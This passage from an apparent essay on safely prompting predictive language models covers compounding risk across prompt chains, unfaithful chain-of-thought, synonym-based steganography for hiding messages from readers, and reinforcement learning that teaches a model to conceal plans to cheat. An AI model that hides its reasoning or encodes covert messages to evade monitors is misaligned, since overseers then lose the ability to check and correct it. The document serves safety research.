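Users can also divide a large task across several prompts, but feeding each output into the next prompt multiplies the improbabilities. With the numbers from the earlier floor argument, the probability of a hostile AI is about 0.01% after one step and 1% after two.

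The risk grows much more slowly with the separate runs that Hubinger and colleagues suggest instead. Three runs with a 0.01% risk each have a total risk of about 0.03%. In general, if each run independently has a probability $p$ of going wrong, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

This chance is about 63% after $1/p$ runs, when Hubinger and colleagues expect the first failure. A cautious user would stop much earlier. If $p=0.0001$, $1/p$ is 10,000 runs, but keeping the total risk below 1% allows only about 100.

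Separate runs suit work that divides into independent parts, such as searching for mistakes in 100 different proofs. They are little use for a proof in which each lemma depends on the one before. Adding steps to a run also raises the risk far more than adding separate runs does. With the same numbers, ten branches of two steps each would each end with a 1% risk, for a total of nearly 10%.

Someone also has to combine the results. If the user pastes 100 outputs into one prompt and presents them as the work of 100 researchers who all posted on the same morning, the prompt describes an improbable situation, which the separate runs had avoided. A person can combine the outputs without this problem but has to read them all.

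Another option is to truthfully label the pasted text as a draft that a language model wrote on request. People now use AI drafts at work every day, so the label needs no strange explanation. However, it also makes it natural to expect that an AI wrote the next paragraph too. The user can counter this by writing the start of that paragraph herself, and there is plenty of recent precedent for a real researcher working from an AI draft.

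Having her check and rewrite each output before it goes into the next prompt helps in a similar way, because the prompt then really does have a human author. But if she has done in a week what the model would predict takes a whole field ten years, the model may still assign some probability to stranger explanations. It interprets the prompt using its own prior, which is the same whether or not the document is genuine.

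### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Reviewing a model's written steps protects people only if those steps are related to how the model reached its answer. They may not be, even if the model imitates human writing accurately, because people often write down their reasoning after they have reached a conclusion. For example, a mathematician may guess a result from a drawing and then publish a proof that doesn't mention the drawing. A model trained on such proofs learns to write them, but the computation it uses may resemble neither the proof nor the drawing.

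A model may, for example, have seen 17 × 24 = 408 often enough to produce the answer at once. It can still write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the total is 408, because that is how people show their work. Each step is correct and is one a person would write, but the steps may have played no part in producing the answer.

A developer can test whether a model relies on its written steps by changing one and letting the model continue. If she changes 340 to 350, a model that relies on the steps should answer 418. A model that still answers 408 may not have used them, or it may have corrected the mistake, as a careful person would. Repeating the test with problems the model can't answer without writing anything down would help distinguish these explanations.

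She can also look for influences that the steps leave out. For example, she could add a remark to the prompt that a professor favours answer C, and compare the model's answers with and without it. Suppose the remark changes the answer to C in 40 cases out of 100, and the written reasoning mentions the professor in only ten of those. In the other 30, the reasoning may look sensible, but it omits something that affected the result, and a reviewer who read only the steps could not tell. Laubrock's experiments with German texts suggest that this kind of gap is realistic, since the models' internal activations distinguished human from AI writing much better than their answers did.

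Later training can widen the gap. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the model's written reasoning human-like, or even readable, if other text leads to correct answers more often. Rewarding steps that look acceptable creates a different problem, because a model that stops planning to cheat gets the same reward as one that still plans to cheat but stops writing about it. Developers who want to use the written steps to detect such plans should therefore keep at least some of their checks out of training.

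### Forcing the reasoning through the text

Dividing the work between separate model calls gives a stronger guarantee. If the second call receives only the text that the first produced, any information that passes between them has to be in that text. This is one attraction of building a system from small routines, as Conjecture suggested, because a person can read everything that passes from one routine to the next.

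The text can still carry information that a reader doesn't notice. If a 200-word note has ten places where either of two synonyms would work, the choice of words can encode ten bits, enough for 1,024 different messages. A person or another model could paraphrase the note before passing it on, which would scramble most such signals but might also lose technical details.

Separation also doesn't explain what happens inside each call. If the steps are large, most of the reasoning stays hidden. People can follow everything when the steps are very small, but the system may no longer be able to do work that depends on weighing many considerations at once. Small steps also take time to read. If a task has 50 steps and each takes two minutes to check, one run needs 100 minutes of review and 1,000 runs need about 208 eight-hour days.

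### Copying choices without copying the process

A more direct way to make the reasoning human would be to train a model on records of people's decisions, such as their choices in psychology experiments. A model that predicted those choices well could be a useful imitator. But several processes can lead to the same choices, and the records may not show which one people used.

In an experiment with two slot machines, one process for choosing between them is to stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. Another is to track each machine's average wins, choosing the one with the higher average and assuming that an untried machine pays half the time. If each person plays only twice, the two processes always predict the same second choice. In a longer game, they can predict different choices. After three wins and then a loss on the left machine, the first process predicts a switch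 to the right machine, while the second predicts another play on the left.

A model trained only on the short games could learn either process and predict the data perfectly. It would also pass a swap test made up of short games. Its steps would have precedent in that people made those choices, but developers couldn't be sure it would choose as people do in a longer game or at higher stakes. Just as training doesn't settle what text a model will produce for unfamiliar prompts, it doesn't settle what reasoning the model will use to produce that text.

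Mistakes may be better evidence than successes of whether a system reasons as people do, because many different processes reach the right answer but fewer go wrong in the same way. A person can usually repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. If a model repeats 200 as easily as seven, its memory doesn't work as a person's does, however well it predicts people's choices elsewhere. Conjecture hoped that an emulation would, when in doubt, fail in human-like ways. Developers could test this by checking whether the system finds the same problems hard as people do, makes mistakes at the same points and improves with the same kinds of help. Training it to reproduce those mistakes would make the test worthless, so developers would have to keep some kinds of mistake out of the training data.

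## What capability the restriction gives up

Restricting an imitator to contexts with human precedent can reduce its capability in three ways. It rules out work that no person or group could have done. It makes the work of exceptional people harder to get, because users can't ask for the best result imaginable. It also loses some ordinary human work through caution, for example when a filter rejects a genuine prompt or developers leave out recent text in case an AI wrote it.

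Only the ban on superhuman work follows from the rule itself, and the other losses depend on how developers apply it. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses one genuine prompt in 20, and a project needs 20 different prompts. If the refusals are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is only 36%. The user can usually reword a refused prompt, and so loses time more than capability. Missing training data is harder to replace. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building datasets large and rich enough to stay useful for training well into the future, but any such dataset goes out of date in fields that move quickly.

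The rule still allows requests for the work of exceptional people. A user can, for example, ask for a great mathematician's notes on a problem she could plausibly have advanced. Perhaps one document in ten million comes from a mathematician of her rank, so a page of her real notes is rare, but it isn't suspicious, because she is a more likely source than a hostile AI. However, exceptional people are few and many of their working notes are private, so the model has less to learn from.

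### The capability elicitation frontier

Hubinger and colleagues say the right amount to ask for is exactly as much as the model can do, which they call the capability elicitation frontier. The frontier moves as models improve. At first, any prompt is safe because the model has no dangerous abilities. Later, careful prompts may still bring out its abilities safely. Eventually the model can do work that no group of people could, and there is no known safe way to get that work by prompting.

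The "median human" level of capability is what an ordinary person would produce, and the "max human" level is what any group of highly capable people could accomplish in perfect conditions over a reasonable period, such as five years.

A user who asks for more than the model can do will often still get its best work, but takes on extra risk without any benefit. The procedure mentioned earlier, trying less and less likely conditions until performance stops improving, is meant to avoid this.

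The table applies this procedure to four prompts that lie between prompt A, the researcher's notes on a bounded problem, and prompt B, the full solution to alignment. The user tries each kind of prompt on the same research tasks, whose answers are known. All the numbers are invented. As in the floor argument, the model's prior probability of a hostile AI is $10^{-6}$, and such an AI would certainly stage the prompt.

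| What the prompt describes | Probability without a hostile AI | Probability of a hostile AI given the prompt | Invented test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experienced researcher makes some progress on the problem | $10^{-1}$ | 0.001% | 52 |
| A leading group solves the problem | $10^{-2}$ | 0.01% | 61 |
| Five years of well-funded work solve several related problems | $10^{-4}$ | 1% | 63 |
| A paper that many experts have confirmed solves most of alignment | $10^{-7}$ | 91% | 63 |

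The score stops improving after the five-year project, so the procedure selects that prompt. It correctly avoids the confirmed paper, which adds much more risk and no capability. But moving from the leading group to the five-year project gains only two points and makes the risk about a hundred times greater, and the procedure has no rule for deciding whether the gain justifies the risk. A cautious user would probably choose the leading group.

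Small gains are also hard to measure. With 100 test tasks, a score near 60 has a standard error of about five points, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. If the user tested each prompt on a separate set of tasks, she would need nearly 5,000 tasks per prompt to detect that difference with reasonable confidence. Using the same tasks for every prompt would reduce that number.

The user also has to run one prompt past the point where the score stops rising, because she can only learn that it has stopped by trying the next condition. In the example, that condition is the most dangerous one. The danger is limited if she only compares the answers with known solutions and doesn't act on them. But she can't tell from a good score who wrote the answers. A hostile AI might do well on a test because it wanted people to trust it, as in Jermyn's example of Alice.

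A more capable model might score 52, 66, 80 and 94 on the same four prompts. Because its score would keep rising, the procedure would lead the user to a prompt with a 91% probability of a hostile AI. Developers therefore need a separate limit on how improbable a prompt may be. That limit would lower the best available score by 14 points here, but would not lower it for the weaker model, so the restriction gives up more performance as models improve.

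### Asking for more than the records contain

Experiments on return-conditioned agents give some idea of how much superhuman conditioning could deliver. These agents learn from recordings of other agents, each labeled with its return (the total reward earned), and they learn which actions accompany which returns. A user can then request a high return, much as one can ask a language model for an excellent proof.

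Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what such an agent learns with unlimited data. If $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the demonstrators take action $a$ in situation $s$, and the user requests return $g$, the agent's probability is

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}.$$

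The agent favours actions that led to the requested return more often than average. If no demonstrator achieved that return, both frequencies are zero, their ratio is undefined, and the data don't determine what the agent will do. An action that no demonstrator takes stays at probability zero, whatever return the user requests.

Requesting a high return can even make the agent perform worse. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise, and the demonstrators choose each half the time. If a user who wants the best result requests a return of 1, the agent always chooses the second action, because only that action ever returns 1. It then averages 0.1 instead of 0.9. Similarly, requesting a complete solution to a famous problem may favour authors who make bold claims over careful authors, who rarely claim to have finished.

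Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average shortfall below the requested return is at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, each worth at most one point, $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an unexpected outcome at each step, and $\alpha$ is the share of recordings that achieve the requested return. In a ten-step task with $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points out of 10 if half the recordings achieve the return. If only one in 1,000 does, the bound is about 100 points, which is uninformative because the task is worth at most 10.

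Good results may be too rare to learn from even when the world is perfectly predictable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task of $H$ steps in which the agent needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recordings, or about ten billion for 20 steps, before a request makes it prefer the right first action.

They also simulated a point moving around a plane with a goal in the centre. The recordings came from random walks that drifted towards the top right. In the hardest version, each step in the goal earned a reward of 1, and each step in a ring around it earned −1. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to earn one. The agents did well when the reward rose gradually as the point approached the goal, because many ordinary walks then contained useful information.

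In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained agents to control simulated walking and running bodies, and scored them on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. When the training recordings mixed medium-quality and expert behaviour, plain imitation scored an average of 71.7 and agents asked for a high return scored 100.0, but copying only the best 10% of recordings scored 104.3. Asking for a high return mainly had the effect of selecting the expert behaviour, which a developer could do by filtering the recordings instead.

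Agents trained on recordings of random behaviour averaged 3.8 when given a target of 40, compared with 2.9 for plain imitation. Asking for an excellent result barely helped when the recordings contained no excellent behaviour to copy.

The agents also followed the requested numbers poorly. In a walking task with medium and expert recordings, a target of 100 produced a return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105. Emmons and colleagues found that the agent could only perform at the two levels in its data. They had to tune the target for each task, which in practice means trying different targets. A user who did the same with a powerful language model might pass the safe limit without noticing.

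Requests can also cover several scores at once. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of formula with a list of returns in place of a single one, so a user could ask for both high performance and high safety. But the share of records that satisfy both can't be larger than the share that satisfy either one alone, so each extra request leaves fewer matching records.

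In some of Emmons and colleagues' tests, agents given a specific goal did much better than agents asked for a high return. In a set of mazes, plain imitation scored 16.7, agents asked for a high return scored 25.6, and agents given the location of the goal scored 53.5. Reaching the goal required combining parts of different recordings, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that asking for a high return can't achieve this in general. Emmons and colleagues speculate that spatial information helped the agents generalise. The equivalent for a language model would be to ask for a proof of a particular lemma without claiming that the proof is brilliant. This comparison is a reasonable guess from experiments on small networks and simulated robots, and it suggests that the most useful part of a prompt is often the part with the best precedent.

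A large language model has learned far more general knowledge than these agents and may respond better to unusual requests, so the experiments are weak evidence about the upper limit of its capability. They are better evidence against assuming that a model can produce an exceptional result just because it understands the request.

### Gains from averaging out mistakes

A model can outperform everyone it learned from without any unusual prompt. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter Transformers to predict the next character in records of human chess games. They started with about one billion games from the website Lichess and removed players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. They then measured each model's strength in 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

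The models limited to players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93% against them. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most probable choices, produced this improvement without any instruction to play like stronger players.

With temperature $\tau$, software usually samples from

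$$p_\tau(y)\propto p(y)^{1/\tau}.$$

Suppose amateurs find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise play one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, an accurate imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. Lowering the temperature works like taking a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every demonstrator faces the same range of situations and contributes equally, an imitator at a temperature of 1 can never do better on average than the best of them.

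The gain came mostly from a few important positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by only about two points on average, from 37.8% to 39.95%, but by more than five points in some positions. A single blunder can lose a game, so avoiding a few blunders makes a large difference.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players make many different mistakes, so a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who sometimes blunders at random. Players rated 1500 share more of their mistakes and don't resemble stronger players in this way. A vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results aren't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

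In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with invented facts about fictional people and places. They created simulated experts, had each write about what it believed, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on the text. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. On each question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

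These gains don't depend on claiming that the author is exceptional, so the rule on prompts barely reduces them. Low temperature can still make a long text unusually free of mistakes. A chess player who avoids serious mistakes on 90% of moves has about a 1.5% chance of avoiding them for 40 moves in a row. A language model reading its own similarly faultless text may infer a stronger author, as with the unbroken run of correct steps discussed earlier. Voting among several separate short answers avoids most of this problem, because the model never reads the result.

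### Asking for a better author

Asking for a better author is different from removing mistakes. People usually ask for one by adding an expert persona to the prompt, such as "You are a leading number theorist". For a pure imitator, a byline or the style of a specialist journal would serve the same purpose.

Abreu and colleagues describe one way this can help, which they call skill selection. People tend to write more about subjects they know, so a legal question phrased as a lawyer would phrase it often precedes a lawyer's answer. A model that learns to follow the relevant experts in each field can become better overall than any one of them. In their experiments, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model could still be highly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. The model could find the right expert mainly from the subject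 of the question, without a vote among experts.

The restriction still allows realistic specialist documents, which have plenty of precedent and lead the model to imitate a knowledgeable author. A persona such as "the greatest mathematician of all time, who never makes mistakes" has little precedent, and the model may respond to it by imitating a novelist or an advertiser. The useful part of a persona is probably the information about the field and the type of document, which a user can supply without exaggeration.

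Tests of personas have to separate this benefit from two others. Adding a persona changes the wording of a prompt, and Gonen and colleagues found that wording alone can affect accuracy. Researchers should therefore compare the expert with several irrelevant personas of similar length. A persona may also make the model more careful, which voting could do as well. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model gets these scores:

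| Prompt | One answer | Majority vote among 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 60 | 70 |
| Expert persona | 64 | 71 |

The persona adds four points to a single answer but only one point to a vote. Most of its benefit in this example would come from avoiding careless mistakes, and a user without the persona could recover nearly all the loss by sampling more answers. If it added four points in both cases, the gain would come from expert knowledge or methods that the ordinary author lacked.

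Results from today's assistants may not apply to pure imitators. Developers have trained assistants to give good answers whatever role the user assigns, so a persona may add little. A base model has no such training and may continue a badly written question with a bad answer, so information about the author could matter much more.

Abreu and colleagues also describe skill generalisation, in which a model combines knowledge that no single expert had. One expert may know where an inventor was born and another which river runs through that town. A model that has learned both facts could name the river even if nobody in the training data could. A narrow rule would forbid the question because no one has recorded an answer, while a sensible rule would allow it because people often combine two facts. The amount of capability lost therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference class. If developers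 required a precedent for every combination of subjects, they would give up one of the main advantages of training a model on text about almost everything.

### Systems trained by reinforcement learning

Developers train the strongest mathematics and programming systems of 2026 with extensive reinforcement learning as well as imitation. For example, they have a system write programs and reward those that pass tests. A developer who used only a restricted imitator would give up whatever this training adds, as well as the superhuman prompts.

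In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought the loss might be small. Developers at the time spent the vast majority of their computing power on pretraining, and the researchers guessed that fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities a model already had. But they acknowledged that if fine-tuning turned a model into something other than a predictor, their approach would require developers to stop fine-tuning or change it substantially. This is a much larger demand today, because developers now depend on reinforcement learning for many of their best results.

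How much capability a restricted imitator would lose depends on what reinforcement learning does. If it makes rare successes common, a user can recover part of the benefit by sampling many answers and checking them. Suppose an imitator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a model further trained with reinforcement learning solves it half the time. The imitator needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and a proof checker could then find the correct answer. Each attempt starts from an ordinary prompt, so choosing among finished answers doesn't create an improbable context, but it takes hundreds of times as much computation as a single attempt.

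This doesn't help if the imitator would succeed only once in a billion attempts, or if nobody can check the answer. Reinforcement learning can also build a successful method from many small improvements, none of which solves the whole problem at first. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found an early version of this difference. Return-conditioned imitation was limited by the best complete runs in the data, while methods that estimate the value of each step can learn good behaviour even from data with no good complete run, though the versions they tested were often unstable.

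Chess shows how large the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning can be. Averaging amateur moves produced a model rated around 1500, which should still lose more often than it wins against Stockfish's lowest level. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The gap should be smaller for work such as choosing a research topic, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success.

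The restriction also limits what a model can gain from reasoning in writing. Hubinger and colleagues expect competitive models to need long written reasoning, partly because it divides a problem into easier predictions and gives the model more computation. A restricted imitator would divide the problem as a person would, but the best approach for a model could be very different, since a model may be able to compare 500 pages at once and still make mistakes in counting. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem.

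They suggest two partial remedies. One is to predict people whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the model's, but this makes the model more likely to attribute the text to an AI. The other is to predict a person whose job is to break a task into parts for an AI. That situation was rather unusual in 2023 and is common now, but the model would naturally predict that an AI writes whatever comes next, as with a labelled AI draft.

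Predictors also waste some effort on details that don't matter, such as which synonym an author will choose. Hubinger and colleagues expect this disadvantage to be small because such details are easier to predict than the content. A prompt with a clear style and format makes them even easier to predict. They also think a predictor can plan how to use its own attention and computing time without becoming an agent with goals in the world. A model that reproduces human planning could therefore handle many tasks that seem to require an agent.

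Commercial assistants pose a further problem because an accurate imitation of a human will claim to be human. This would mislead users, and Hubinger and colleagues note that the proposed EU AI Act would restrict it. They suggest having the model predict a person who is pretending to be an AI, or using a second model to rewrite the answer. Both keep a human author in principle, but the first makes the prompt more unusual. Developers of an internal research tool could just tell users what the system is.

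### Whether human-level work is enough

Critics can reasonably argue that a restricted imitator would be uncompetitive. If one company accepts the restriction and another doesn't, customers will probably prefer the more capable system. The careful company may then lose the income and influence it needs for its caution to matter. Lucassen's analysis includes this kind of risk, where a developer asks for too little and someone else causes a disaster in the meantime.

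Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first models able to transform society will still be below the max-human level, so that careful prompting can bring out everything useful they can do. People could then use those models to help align the next, more powerful ones. On this view, the restriction only has to remain competitive for a limited period. But nobody knows whether that period will be long enough to finish that alignment work. Models also don't reach the max-human level in every field at once, so the period could end in programming while they are still below that level in experimental biology.

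Human-level work can be very valuable if it is cheap and plentiful. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reports that imitation training is usually faster and cheaper than reinforcement learning, and that a small network can run much faster than a slow computer program it learns to copy. Similarly, a language model can write a page faster than its human demonstrators could, and developers can run many copies of it.

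The benefit of more copies depends on how much of the work people can divide. Let $s$ be the share of a project that has to happen in order, and $n$ the number of copies that work on the rest. The project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{n}}.$$

If 20% of a five-year project has to be done in sequence, 100 copies working at human speed would finish it in about 12.5 months, and a million copies would still need a year. If the 100 copies also worked ten times faster than people, they would need between five and six weeks. But if a person has to rewrite each output before it becomes the next prompt, her speed will soon limit the sequential part.

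Hubinger and colleagues also point out that researchers are much more productive on some days than on others. A model that imitated one researcher who had slept well and was in a good mood could help to design experiments, criticise arguments and write code. Suppose one day in 20 is excellent. A prompt that describes one such day is plausible, but a diary of 20 in a row would have a probability of about $10^{-26}$ if the days were independent. To get 20 days of excellent work, the user should therefore ask for each day in a separate prompt, with its own problem, and keep within the limit on the number of runs.

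Whether competent human-level work is enough depends on whether the task is a contest. Checking 10,000 old proofs for mistakes, repeating published experiments, testing safety measures and documenting old software are equally useful whether or not a competitor has a more powerful system. A large supply of such work would greatly improve all of these. Defending a network against a superhuman attacker is different, because the defender may need to find weaknesses at least as quickly as the attacker. In such cases, a restriction that only the defender accepts could make the outcome worse.

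The rule also has to cover everyone with access to the model. Training a powerful predictor is expensive, but trying a riskier prompt takes almost no effort. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a curious member of a careful team asking for stock prices at their planned retirement date and receiving a manipulative answer. A laboratory that restricted only its official research prompts could give up a great deal of capability and gain little safety, because its staff could still enter any prompt they liked.
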